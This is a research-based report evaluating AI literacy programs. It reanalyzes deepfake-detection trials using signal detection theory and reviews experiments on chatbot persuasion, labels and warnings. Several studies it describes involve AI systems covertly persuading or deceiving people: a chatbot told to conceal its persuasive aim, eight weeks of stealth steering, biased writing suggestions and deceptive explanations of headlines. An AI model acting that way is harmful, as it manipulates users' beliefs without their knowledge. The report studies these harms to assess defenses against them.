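The calculation is rough in other ways. The difference was not statistically significant, so the true share of the gain that lasts could be zero or well above 38%. Multiplying averages also assumes that the people who finish are typical. The program does less good than the calculation suggests if careful people finish and trusting people never open the email, and more if the organizers find the people most at risk.

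### Four harms

In March 2022, a deepfake video showed President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainians to surrender. Shortly before Slovakia's 2023 elections, a deepfake recording had an opposition leader discussing election fraud. *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, a European Parliament briefing (Bentzen, 2025), gives both examples. Literacy could affect whether voters question such a clip, judge it correctly and pass it on. Its effect on sharing may matter most, because a person who doesn't share a fake also protects people who never took the lesson.

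A course on AI's telltale errors covers only part of the problem. According to Bentzen, "cheap fakes", made by altering content with conventional technology, still outnumbered deepfakes in the 2024 elections. Literacy can also backfire. The more people know about deepfakes, the more easily a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as one, an effect called the "liar's dividend". A program against political deepfakes therefore has to show that its students still believe real footage.

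**Voice-clone fraud.** People can avoid this fraud without the hardest step, telling a cloned voice from a real one. If a customer gets an urgent call for money from someone who sounds like her son, she can hang up and call him back on a number she already has. The lesson has to get her to notice the situation and always follow that rule. Employers can make such a rule compulsory. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) mentions a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with a deepfaked chief financial officer. A company rule against approving large payments on the basis of a call might have prevented the theft, however good the fake was.

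**Persuasion by a chatbot.** The user usually knows that he is talking to a machine, so there may be nothing fake to detect, but he may not notice that it is pushing him in one direction. Bengio and colleagues summarize an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about social media with the help of biased AI suggestions. Their beliefs shifted by 13 points, and fewer than 30% detected the bias. A literacy program could help people recognize the push, as the notice about AI's motives did when it halved political persuasion. Judgment is harder to define here than with fakes, since being persuaded is sometimes good. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, talking to an AI model reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points. A good test would check whether people resist false arguments and still accept sound ones.

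**Intimate images made without consent.** In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, again cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said someone had made such images of them. Bentzen reports that 99% of the people targeted are women. These images do harm even when no one is fooled. A girl whose classmates pass around a fake nude of her is humiliated even if they all know an app made it, so teaching them to recognize AI images does not help her.

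Schools have reported students using "nudify" apps on their classmates. Lessons on consent and the consequences could stop some of them from making or forwarding the pictures, and victims could learn how to get images taken down. Organizers who claim either benefit should measure it directly, for example by asking students anonymously what they have made or shared, because a quiz on detecting fakes can't show whether a program reduces this harm.

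### How well people detect fakes without training

The usual reference point for how well people detect fakes is a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues, which covered 56 studies and 86,155 participants. Müller and Choong report that participants' average accuracy was 55.5% overall and 62% for audio, compared with about 50% for guessing. Many of the fakes in those studies are now old, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 give a much wider range of results.

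People can still do well at telling some AI-generated images from real ones. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that 1,664 adults averaged 85.2% accuracy on a mixture of real portraits and ones made with ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports an accuracy of only 54% among 165 people. Pavão deliberately chose difficult cases, with fakes made in Midjourney, which probably explains most of the gap. A vendor could therefore make the public look good or bad at detection through the choice of images alone.

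Müller and Choong tested audio with an online game in which 1,768 people judged clips from 138 voice systems. The players caught 71.2% of the fakes, but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which anyone can rent. Barrington and colleagues found a similar rate, 60.8%, with one such service, ElevenLabs. Müller and Choong's players learned the right answer after every clip, so people with no practice may do worse.

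More worryingly, players of the new game recognized only 64.1% of genuine recordings, compared with 72.7% in a 2021 version, while their accuracy on fakes barely changed. The two games used different recordings and different volunteers, but the result is consistent with the public becoming more suspicious without getting better at telling real voices from fake ones.

Fake video has become much harder to spot. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, five-second silent clips of people speaking. The volunteers caught 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two older collections, but only 52.6% of those from recent generators. They also called 24% of the real videos fake, so they would have caught about 24% of the fakes if they couldn't tell the two apart. They could still see signs of fakery in many of the clips,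 and the paper is too pessimistic in calling the 52.6% barely above chance. Sound might also have helped, since Bengio and colleagues report that fakes combining video, audio and text seem easier to detect than text or audio alone.

People seem to do little better than guess at whether a text was written by a machine. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) asked 1,054 people to judge news passages. Across 2,318 judgments, they rated human and machine writing about equally human. But roughly 98% of the passages were machine-written, so very few of the judgments can have been about human writing, and the test could easily have missed a modest ability to tell the two apart. The models were also old, with GPT-4o the newest, and later ones are unlikely to be easier to catch.

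The evidence is mixed on whether familiarity with AI helps people recognize it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites research in which people who write with language models every day recognized AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. But *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) describes a study in which 284 people tried to tell a chatbot from a human in live conversation, and neither knowledge of language models nor frequent chatbot use was consistently linked to accuracy. Daily practice with one kind of text may teach people something that a general course does not.

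### Why lessons about visible flaws have a falling ceiling

The 13-point gain came from illustrated tips on spotting merged fingers, glossy skin and incomprehensible lettering. Most of the example images came from DALL-E 3, a generator released in 2023. Lessons like this can only help with fakes that still have visible flaws.

The share of fakes that have a visible flaw limits how many a person can catch. Suppose people call 24% of real videos fake, as the students did, and treat a flawless fake just like a real video. If 80% of fakes have a visible flaw, someone who has learned the lesson perfectly will catch all of those and 24% of the rest, or about 85% of all fakes. If only 40% have a flaw, she will catch at most 54%, and if only 10% do, at most 32%. Better teaching cannot raise these limits. She can catch more only by becoming more suspicious of all videos, and then she will reject more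 real ones too.

People may already be unable to distinguish the videos of at least one generator from real ones. LTX 2.3, released in March 2026, can turn a still photo into a video. Students in a study by Shykula and colleagues called 25.2% of these clips fake, almost exactly the rate at which they called real videos fake. Several automated detectors did comparatively well on the same generator, so its videos do contain traces of how they were made, though apparently none that people can see.

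Professional skill doesn't remove the problem. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) tested two practicing forensic voice examiners, who listened without their usual tools. In English, they caught 94% of the sentences in recordings made entirely with a 2022 system, but 65% of those made with a 2024 system. In Czech, their working language, they caught 84% and 63%. Two examiners are too few to generalize from, but their Czech results show the trade-off between catching fakes and accepting genuine speech. One accepted every sentence in the genuine recordings but missed 12 of 16 in the newer system's full fakes. The other caught all 16 but called 11 of 16 genuine sentences fake.

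The ceiling does not fall with every release. The students caught about three quarters of the videos from two recent generators, Grok Imagine 1.0 and Wan 2.6. Kim and Kim suggest that people may also pick up new clues as they see more AI content. But a deceiver can choose the generator that works best, so an average across generators will overstate how much protection the lesson gives. An out-of-date lesson may even do harm. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a Turing test study in Finland, found that people with strong insider knowledge could still mistake AI answers for human ones if their ideas of what AI cannot do were outdated. It warns that relying on supposedly human features of language may give a false sense of security.

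Calling back on a known number, or looking for the original source of a video, will still work when the fakes are perfect. But these checks take effort, and people will not run a reverse image search on everything in their feed. A program that teaches checking therefore needs good evidence that its students actually check things.

### Whether false text deserves more attention than video

Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026), in *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, argue that text is a bigger threat than deepfakes and that the obsession with deepfakes overlooks it. They rely on a meta-analysis from the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium in which both have roles. The meta-analysis combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*.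 In more recent studies, people found AI-generated text more accurate and credible, while they grew more skeptical of deepfakes and other visual misinformation. Text is also cheap to produce and easy to tailor, and companies are building AI-written answers into search and messaging. Valenzuela and Herasimenka add that the meta-analysis may underestimate the danger, because most of the studies used fixed passages and chatbots seem to be more persuasive.

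The argument about text is more convincing than the argument about video. People who distrust all video will rate deepfakes as less credible even if they can't identify them, and the students who watched the newest fakes missed nearly half. Valenzuela and Herasimenka themselves open with the example of a former French ambassador who shared a fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv. Credibility ratings don't measure which medium does more harm, and there is no reason for a program against phone fraud or intimate images to switch to text.

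Funders have reason to worry that a course consisting mostly of spotting fake pictures will do little against political falsehoods and chatbot persuasion. Visual clues such as extra fingers don't help with text, and knowing that a machine wrote something doesn't settle whether it is true. Readers may be better at judging whether text is true than at telling whether a machine wrote it. Of the false AI-written items in *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants recognized 58.6% as machine-written and correctly judged 75.1% to be false.

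## Testing whether people can tell real images from AI-made ones

The simplest way to test a lesson on deepfakes is to show people some fakes afterwards and count how many they catch. That number can rise even if nobody has become better at telling real from fake, because people who have grown more suspicious call more images fake, including real ones.

AI models that judge images are an extreme example of how a high score on either real or AI-made images alone can mislead. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of AI-made portraits but recognized only 31.8% of real photographs as real, because it labeled about 87% of the images AI-made. Llama 4 Maverick did the opposite, accepting 98.5% of the real photographs but catching only 9.1% of the portraits made with ChatGPT-4o.

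### Separating ability from suspicion

Psychologists separate the two with signal detection theory, which starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of fakes that a person calls fake. The false-alarm rate is the share of real images that she calls fake. From these come a measure of discrimination, written d′ ("d-prime"), and a measure of response bias, written c:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

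c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone with a d′ of zero calls real images fake as often as she calls fake images fake, which means she can't tell them apart. A positive c means she leans toward answering "real", and a negative c means she leans toward "fake".

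Suppose one viewer catches 84% of fakes but also calls 50% of real images fake, while another catches 50% of fakes and calls 16% of real images fake. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they are about equally good at telling real images from fakes. They differ only in c, their bias toward answering "real" or "fake", which is about −0.5 for the first viewer and +0.5 for the second. A lesson that moved the second viewer's rates to match the first's would raise detection of fakes by 34 points without improving the viewer's ability to tell the two kinds of image apart.

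The theory assumes that images vary in how suspicious they look, and that real and fake ones form two bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, a person who sees one real and one fake image side by side will pick out the fake 76% of the time if her d′ is 1, and 92% of the time if it is 2.

### Five short lessons compared

The 13-point gain from illustrated tips, mentioned earlier, comes from *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, by Dominique Geissler, Claire Robertson and Stefan Feuerriegel. They recruited 1,200 American adults online, kept 1,112 after excluding careless respondents, and randomly assigned them to one of five lessons or to a control group with no lesson.

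One group read tips about five kinds of error in AI images, such as merged fingers or inconsistent shadows. A second group read the same tips, each with an example image. A third played a game in which they had 30 seconds to click on the error in each image. A fourth judged ten images and learned after each one whether they were right. The last group read a paragraph on how image generators work. Everyone then judged 15 new images, ten of them fake.

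This first study was exploratory, so the team repeated it with a preregistered plan and 600 new recruits, of whom they kept 561. The d′ and c values in the table come from putting the paper's group averages into the formulas above. The paper does not report them.

| Lesson | Fakes caught / real images accepted, first study | d′ / c | Fakes caught / real images accepted, preregistered study | d′ / c |
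|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 61.3% / 84.0% | 1.28 / 0.35 | 68.5% / 83.3% | 1.45 / 0.24 |
| Written tips | 68.8% / 83.0% | 1.44 / 0.23 | 79.8% / 77.7% | 1.59 / −0.04 |
| Illustrated tips | 74.3% / 80.0% | 1.49 / 0.09 | 81.1% / 83.1% | 1.84 / 0.04 |
| Game | 65.7% / 81.4% | 1.30 / 0.24 | 77.7% / 74.8% | 1.43 / −0.05 |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% / 84.3% | 1.26 / 0.38 | 69.2% / 85.0% | 1.54 / 0.27 |
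| How generators work | 64.5% / 84.0% | 1.37 / 0.31 | 71.8% / 80.2% | 1.43 / 0.14 |

In the first study, the illustrated tips raised d′ by about 0.21, meaning people got somewhat better at telling real images from fake ones. The tips also lowered c by about 0.26, meaning people became readier to say "fake". The change in c alone would have raised detection from 61% to about 71%, so it accounts for roughly nine of the 13 points gained. The change in d′ is equivalent to going from about 82% to 85% correct when picking the fake out of a pair.

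Of the five lessons, the illustrated tips tested in the preregistered study have the best support. They raised d′, a measure of how well people tell real images from fake ones, by about 0.39. Only around half of the gain in spotting fakes came from people being more willing to call any image fake.

In the preregistered study, the game raised detection of fakes by nine points, but it also led players to reject more real images. Both effects were statistically significant. Players were no better than the control group at telling real images from fakes (their d′ was 1.43, against 1.45 for the control group), so the whole gain came from greater suspicion. An evaluation that tested only fakes would have counted the game as a success.

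The paragraph on how image generators work did not significantly improve detection in either study. It was very short, so a full course might do better.

In the first study, the control group would have shared 14.7% of the images they had correctly identified as fake, compared with 6.3% for the group that saw the illustrated tips. The preregistered study found no significant effect on sharing.

The effect of the illustrated tips lasted better in the preregistered study. Two weeks later, people who had seen them caught 77.5% of a fresh set of fakes, against 68.9% in the control group, a significant difference. About 68% of the original gain remained, compared with 38% in the first study. (The lower figure would mean a half-life of around ten days if the loss were steady.)

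Some features of the design make the numbers less certain. Each participant saw only five real images, and many accepted all five as real, which gives a false-alarm rate of zero. That makes z infinite, so d′ calculated for individuals would need a correction, and d′ from group averages is only approximate. The team also excluded anyone who gave the same answer to every image, which is a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying but would also remove anyone who came out of a lesson believing that everything is fake.

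### What an inconclusive test cannot show

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons improved detection "while maintaining trust in real images". In the first study, people who had seen the illustrated tips accepted 80.0% of real images as real, four percentage points less than the control group. The difference was not statistically significant, but the lack of significance is weak evidence that the tips did not reduce trust.

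Researchers can use an equivalence test to show that nothing important changed. They decide in advance how large a change would matter, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies inside that margin. The team chose a margin of five percentage points either way. For the illustrated tips, the interval for the loss of accuracy on real images ran from −1.3 to 9.2 points, so the tips could have slightly improved accuracy or reduced it by about nine points, almost twice the margin.

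That result is inconclusive under the team's own analysis plan. None of the equivalence tests in either study established equivalence, yet the paper treats the results as support for the hypothesis that the lessons did not make people more skeptical.

Combining the two studies, weighted by precision, gives an average loss of about 2.6 points for the illustrated tips, with a 95% interval from roughly −1 to 6. The loss of trust may well be small, but these studies haven't shown that it is. If results vary as much as they did in the first study, a trial would need nearly 500 people in each group, rather than about 185, to have an 80% chance of confirming that a harmless lesson stayed within the margin. Showing everyone more than five real images would reduce the number of people needed.

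One of the paper's robustness checks finds a significant loss for the illustrated tips, but it deserves little weight. The check restored responses to images that participants had seen before or that had failed to load. These were only 2–3% of the total, too few to explain why the check's confidence interval is about 30% narrower than the original, and participants may have been counted twice.

### When fakes are rare

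Two thirds of the images in that experiment were fake, so someone who answered "fake" every time would have been right 67% of the time, about as often as the control group. In most settings fakes are much rarer, so mistaking real images for fakes matters more than correctly identifying fakes.

If 100 out of 10,000 images were fake, people performing at the control group's rates in the first study would catch 61 of the fakes and wrongly reject 1,587 real images. After the illustrated tips, they would catch 74 and wrongly reject 1,981. In both cases, about 4% of their "fake" verdicts would be correct. For each additional fake they caught, they would reject about 30 more real images. The preregistered study's figures are slightly better, with the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct rising from 4.0% to 4.6%.

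If people still caught 61 of the 100 fakes, they could mislabel at most 61 of the 9,900 real images for a "fake" verdict to be right at least half the time. That would take a d′ of about 2.8, more than twice the control group's.

In real life, people would probably reject fewer than one real image in five. They expect fewer fakes in a family chat than in an experiment about fakes, so they would be less likely to call an image fake and would miss more fakes. d′ should change less than the percentages when people expect fewer fakes, which is one reason to report both.

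The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the person does next. If a customer suspects that a call from her son is fake, hangs up and calls him back, she loses only a minute if the call was real. If a voter decides that a genuine recording of a politician taking a bribe is AI-made, the harm is much greater. False alarms are therefore much less of a problem when lessons teach people to check what they suspect than when they teach people to decide on the spot whether it is real.

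### Rechecking a trial with intelligence analysts

Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, report that their training raised accuracy by 9 points, with most of the improvement on real images. This would be very good news if it held, because the training would make people both less suspicious and more accurate.

Thirty-two US government intelligence analysts each judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute online session with an expert, and then judged 40 more. The session covered the same five kinds of error as the tips, using 50 AI-made images and seven real ones. The real images had flaws from compression or poor focus, so that analysts would learn not to treat every flaw as proof of AI.

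The team divided the images into two sets, A and B. By random assignment, some analysts saw set A before the training and set B after it (the AB group), and the others saw them in the opposite order (the BA group). This is called a crossover design. The published regression coefficients, which are rounded, give the following average accuracies:

| Group | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
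| AB | Set A: 72% | Set B: 73% |
| BA | Set B: 68% | Set A: 78% |

On set A, accuracy was 72% without training and 78% with it. On set B, it was 68% and 73%. The training therefore seems to have added 5 or 6 points. The paper's figure of 9 points comes from a different comparison, and its predicted accuracy of 82% after training is higher than either group achieved.

Kamali and colleagues estimated the training effect from the interaction between group and phase, which is the BA group's improvement minus the AB group's. To see what that measures, let *a* and *b* be the accuracy of untrained analysts on sets A and B, and let *t* be the gain from training.

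AB group's improvement = (b + t) − a

BA group's improvement = (a + t) − b

Interaction = BA improvement − AB improvement = 2(a − b)

The training effect *t* cancels out. What remains is twice the difference in difficulty between the two sets, so an interaction of 9 points means that set A was about 4.5 points easier. To recover *t*, average the two improvements instead. In the regression, the phase coefficient (1 point) is the AB group's improvement, so:

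t = phase coefficient + ½ × interaction = 1 + 4.5 = 5.5 points

This correction can be calculated from the published coefficients alone, although the paper does not include it. The same arithmetic gives approximate confidence intervals, because the average of two independent improvements has half the standard error of their difference.

| Images | Published effect | Corrected effect (approximate 95% interval) |
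|---|---|---|
| All | 9 points | 5.5 points (2 to 9) |
| Real | 14 points | 3 points (−4 to 10) |
| AI-made | 4 points | 8 points (3 to 13) |

The correction reverses the main finding. Most of the improvement was on fakes, as in other trials, and the gain on real images could be zero.

Other figures in the paper are consistent with the corrected version. The BA group began with set B, so if set A was 4.5 points easier, that group should have started about 4.5 points behind, and it started 4 points behind. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics gained 9.2 points on average, those with less than a year gained 5.4, and those with more than a year gained 2.0. These three groups were roughly equal in size, so the overall gain should be near 5.5 points.

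In the paper's signal detection analysis, which averages the two groups and so removes the difference in difficulty, d′ rose by 0.36 and c fell by 0.12, though the change in c was not significant. These changes are also almost exactly what the corrected effects imply. The published effects would instead imply that c rose, meaning that analysts had become more inclined to say "real".

The same problem affects the results for different types of image. The paper reports a 40-point effect on portraits and suggests that the training drew analysts' attention to waxy skin. A simpler explanation is that set A happened to contain much easier portraits.

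The corrected result still favors the training, but the trial had no untrained group. Every analyst had judged 40 images before seeing the second set, so the 5.5 points include any benefit from practice. That benefit may be small, because the control group in the online experiment hardly improved between its two tests. But those tests were two weeks apart, while the analysts saw their two sets half an hour apart.

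### Training people on faces

Lessons about AI-made faces show the loss of trust in real images more clearly. In *A Study of Training Strategies on Enhancing Human Detection of AI-Synthesized Faces* (2025), Chen, Seo and colleagues gave 237 Americans two rounds of training. Accuracy on fakes rose from 52% before training to 70% at the end, while accuracy on real faces fell from 64% to 57%. By the formulas above, d′ rose by about 0.29 and c fell by about 0.33. This study had no untrained group either.

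Some participants had studied only flaws in AI-made faces, and others had also seen real faces during training. Between the first and second rounds, accuracy on real faces fell from 59% to 54% in the flaws-only group but hardly changed in the other two. Chen and colleagues suggest that people who see no real faces while training learn to call everything fake. The study did not clearly establish a difference between the groups, but adding real examples to a lesson takes little effort.

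People can catch more fakes after training and still be unable to tell them from real images. In another trial, *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary viewers caught 31% of fake faces without training and 51% with a five-minute lesson. Untrained viewers called real faces fake more often than they called fake faces fake (d′ = −0.49), while trained viewers' performance was no different from guessing (d′ = −0.07).

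Super-recognizers, people with an exceptional memory for faces, did much better. Between the untrained and trained groups, their d′ rose from about zero to 0.74 and their c fell from 0.32 to about zero. These groups were separate samples, not randomly assigned, so the size of the training effect is less certain than in a randomized trial.

Longer training may achieve more. *Humans trained to spot AI faces in battle against deepfake fraud*, a news release from the University of Victoria in Canada, describes training that improved detection of AI faces by nearly 30% in under an hour. Researchers replicated the result in a second country. They used only faces from StyleGAN, a family of older face generators. Amy Dawel, one of the researchers, says they still need to find out whether the skill carries over to other AI-made faces.

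People can get better at detecting AI-made images without losing trust in real ones. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), seeing a few examples raised accuracy on AI-made images from 42% to 56% and on real ones from 78% to 82%. This raised d′, a measure of how well people tell the two apart, from about 0.56 to 1.06. So if a program reduces trust in real images, its vendor can't excuse the loss as inevitable.

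### Distrust beyond the test

The same question applies to inoculation games, which teach people to recognize manipulation techniques before they encounter them. In *Bad News*, for example, the player spreads misinformation. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham used a signal detection method to reanalyze five studies of two such games. Where the true and false news items were comparable, the games had not made players better at telling them apart, only more likely to call any item false.

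Almog Simchon and colleagues challenged that finding in 2025. They applied signal detection theory to 33 inoculation experiments and found better discrimination with no general shift toward distrust. Their larger analysis covers more kinds of lesson than the two games, so both results could be right. Buyers still need the d′ for the particular game they are considering.

Broader lessons can also make people doubt true information. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) ran survey experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false claims, but also in true ones. If most of what people read is true, a small drop in belief in true claims can outweigh a larger drop in belief in false ones.

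In *Breaking the illusion*, Deng and Ahmed (2025) raise the same worry about programs devoted to deepfakes and propose ordinary news literacy as an alternative. In their survey of 1,008 Americans, people with more news literacy were better at identifying deepfakes and shared fewer of them, but this is only a correlation.

Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether politicians benefit from falsely calling real scandals misinformation, a benefit known as the "liar's dividend". Participants learned of a real scandal, and some then read a statement in which the politician made that false claim. The claim won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but had little effect when they had seen it on video.

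Video was still persuasive evidence when the team ran those experiments. It may be less persuasive now that people have seen how convincing AI video can be, and a course that dwells on perfect fakes could speed up that decline. Organizers can test whether a course has this effect by showing students a genuine recording and a false denial of what it shows, then asking which they believe.

### Confidence and self-rated literacy

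People who overrate their ability to spot fakes may skip a check that would have caught one. In the face training study by Chen and colleagues, participants rated their confidence in each answer from 50%, for a guess, to 100%. On the harder of two kinds of fake, they were right 50.5% of the time but about 80% confident. Training raised confidence in judging fakes from 77% to 86%, in line with better performance. But confidence in judging real faces stayed at about 80% even though accuracy fell.

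Practice may also raise confidence without improving skill. In the first study by Geissler and colleagues, people who had practiced with feedback rated their confidence at 74 out of 100, the highest of any group, compared with 68 in the control group, but they caught slightly fewer fakes than the control group. The difference in confidence was not statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence.

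Evaluations of AI literacy programs often measure little besides such self-assessments. A typical questionnaire asks people how far they agree with statements such as "I can recognize AI-generated images" and averages the answers into a score. This kind of questionnaire costs little to run and can be used for any course. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Tomáš Lintner, which found that most AI literacy scales rely on self-report. The review also found limited evidence that the scales measure what they are meant to measure, or that scores change when people's skills do.

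In the online experiment, participants rated their knowledge of deepfakes and their experience with deepfake detection, search engines, reverse image searches and AI image generation. In the control group, the five ratings together accounted for 2.4% of the variation in how many fakes people caught, no more than chance would produce. Confidence after the test predicted accuracy on fakes little better, with a correlation of 0.12.

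Self-ratings can also fall while performance holds up. Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, found that tips on detection techniques improved both detection and self-rated AI literacy, with videos raising the self-ratings most. A week later, participants still detected deepfakes well, but self-rated literacy had fallen in some groups. An evaluator who had only the self-ratings would have concluded that the lesson was wearing off.

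People may not know whether they tend to judge images as real or AI-generated. In *Bridging the Gap*, participants reported which answer they chose when they could not decide about an image. Among those shown everyday scenes, 70% said "AI-generated", as did 89% of those shown more specialized scenes. Yet the second group called only 40% of the AI-made images AI-generated and judged most of the real ones to be real. The question covered only undecided cases, so these answers do not strictly contradict the participants' judgments, but they suggest far more suspicion than participants showed.

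A quiz on how AI works is more objective than a self-rating, but it measures a different skill from judging images. Someone can explain how an image generator learns from millions of pictures and still miss a floating saucer in a generated one. A program that claims to protect people from fake images should therefore test them on new images, including enough real ones to measure how often they mistake real images for fakes. Confidence ratings also help, because they can show whether students leave the course more confident than their results justify.

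## Testing whether people resist persuasion and fraud

Being able to spot AI images does little to help people resist a chatbot's arguments, because they usually know already that they are talking to a machine. A trial of a lesson on resisting persuasion or fraud therefore has to measure what people believe or do afterwards, such as how they plan to vote or whether they hand over money.

### How much chatbots change minds

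*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the 12-point shift in political views mentioned earlier. UK adults rated their agreement with political statements, talked to a language model for two to ten turns, and rated the statements again. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a message it had written, and the advantage was 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

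Until recently, nearly all such experiments measured only attitudes, and attitudes and behavior do not always change together. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) describes large experiments that measured both and reports sizable effects on behavior too.

Most of these studies paid people to have a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose the subject themselves. First, 3,160 registered voters spent four weeks getting used to a chatbot platform built for the study. For the next eight weeks, one randomly chosen group had a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. At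 the end, some of the people who had used the ordinary chatbot had a single, openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes toward basic income by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single conversation in which the persuasion was open. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, those shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points. The main obstacle to hidden persuasion was a lack of opportunity. Basic income never came up for 40% of the people with the persuasive chatbot, even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, their attitudes shifted by only about 0.06 standard deviations.

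A lesson that halved both effects would therefore prevent a shift of about 0.02 standard deviations from two months of hidden steering, and 0.18 from one open conversation. A program against chatbot persuasion may have much less to prevent in ordinary use than the survey experiments suggest. But Velez and colleagues tested only one policy, with a chatbot told to be subtle. Their result is also a poor guide to fraud, because a swindler starts the conversation and keeps it on the subject.

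### Labels and warnings

A common proposal is to label AI-made messages. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with policy arguments that were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or unlabeled. The arguments moved views by 9.74 points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

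Other results on AI labels are mixed. A survey of the research, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), describes an experiment in which people found arguments less persuasive when labeled as written by an AI than by a human, especially a human expert. In another, people who learned that advice came from an AI thought the source less competent but were just as willing to use the advice.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. People with no label moved 12.6 points toward the chatbot's position, and people with a prominent "AI-generated" label moved 13.1. An equivalence test ruled out a label effect larger than 3.7 points either way. Almost all participants (98–99%), including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI, which may explain why the label had so little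 effect.

A third group also read the chatbot's actual instructions, which set out the position it would argue for and its method, and ordered it to conceal that it was trying to persuade. Their views moved only 6.3 points. They also found the chatbot colder and the campaign behind it less acceptable.

The much vaguer notice tested in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* worked about as well. In Reed Orchinik and David Rand's first experiment, on housing policy, the notice reduced the chatbot's effect by 1.8 points out of 100. In their second, on 15 political questions, it reduced the effect by 3.2 points, though the confidence interval just included zero. Revealing which side the chatbot would argue for made no detectable difference.

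Across both experiments, the average reduction was 48%, or about 2 points. (These are separate averages that weight the results differently, so 2 points is not half of the average shift, which was 8.4.)

The two papers suggest that a course should spend less time on how to recognize a chatbot and more on what its operator might want. But participants in both read the warning immediately before the conversation, and a course cannot time its warnings that way. Fraudsters also will not publish their chatbots' instructions.

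### The study behind the claim about knowledgeable users

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states, in a passage about manipulation, that people who know a lot about AI are just as likely to be deceived. Its only reference for this claim is a 2025 paper by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, which almost certainly describes the experiment with 284 people mentioned earlier. In a Turing test, people exchange messages with an unseen partner and decide whether it is a human or a machine, so "deceived" here means mistaking a machine for a person. Nobody was trying to change participants' opinions or get their money.

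An earlier experiment by the same researchers supports the same conclusion. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) gave people five minutes with a human, GPT-4 or one of two weaker chatbots. They told GPT-4 to use slang, make spelling mistakes and not take the game too seriously, and 54% of its partners judged it to be human. People who said they knew more about how language models work did no better (p = .869), and neither did people who used chatbots often.

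Jones and Bergen concluded that learning about AI might not prevent deception, but added that researchers should test this directly by training people. Both experiments suggest that general familiarity with AI does not help people recognize a chatbot posing as human. They provide little evidence about persuasion, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot shifted people's views by more than 12 points even though nearly all of them knew it was a chatbot.

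*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems* (2024) comes closer to testing whether knowledge protects people from persuasion. Participants judged news headlines with the help of AI explanations, some of them deceptive. The deceptive explanations increased belief in false headlines more among people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the headline. But the study measured knowledge of the topic rather than of AI, and it again relied on self-ratings.

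### LLMimic

Many AI literacy courses are based on the assumption that people who understand how a language model works will be harder to persuade. Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Train Yourself as an LLM* with LLMimic, a tutorial in which the learner plays a model in training. Learners go through the main stages of training by predicting the next word in a text, then imitating sample answers, then picking whichever of two answers a scoring model rates higher. The tutorial takes about 15 minutes and also covers persuasion. For example, learners write persuasive messages about losing weight and see how a model uses emotional appeals and personal details.

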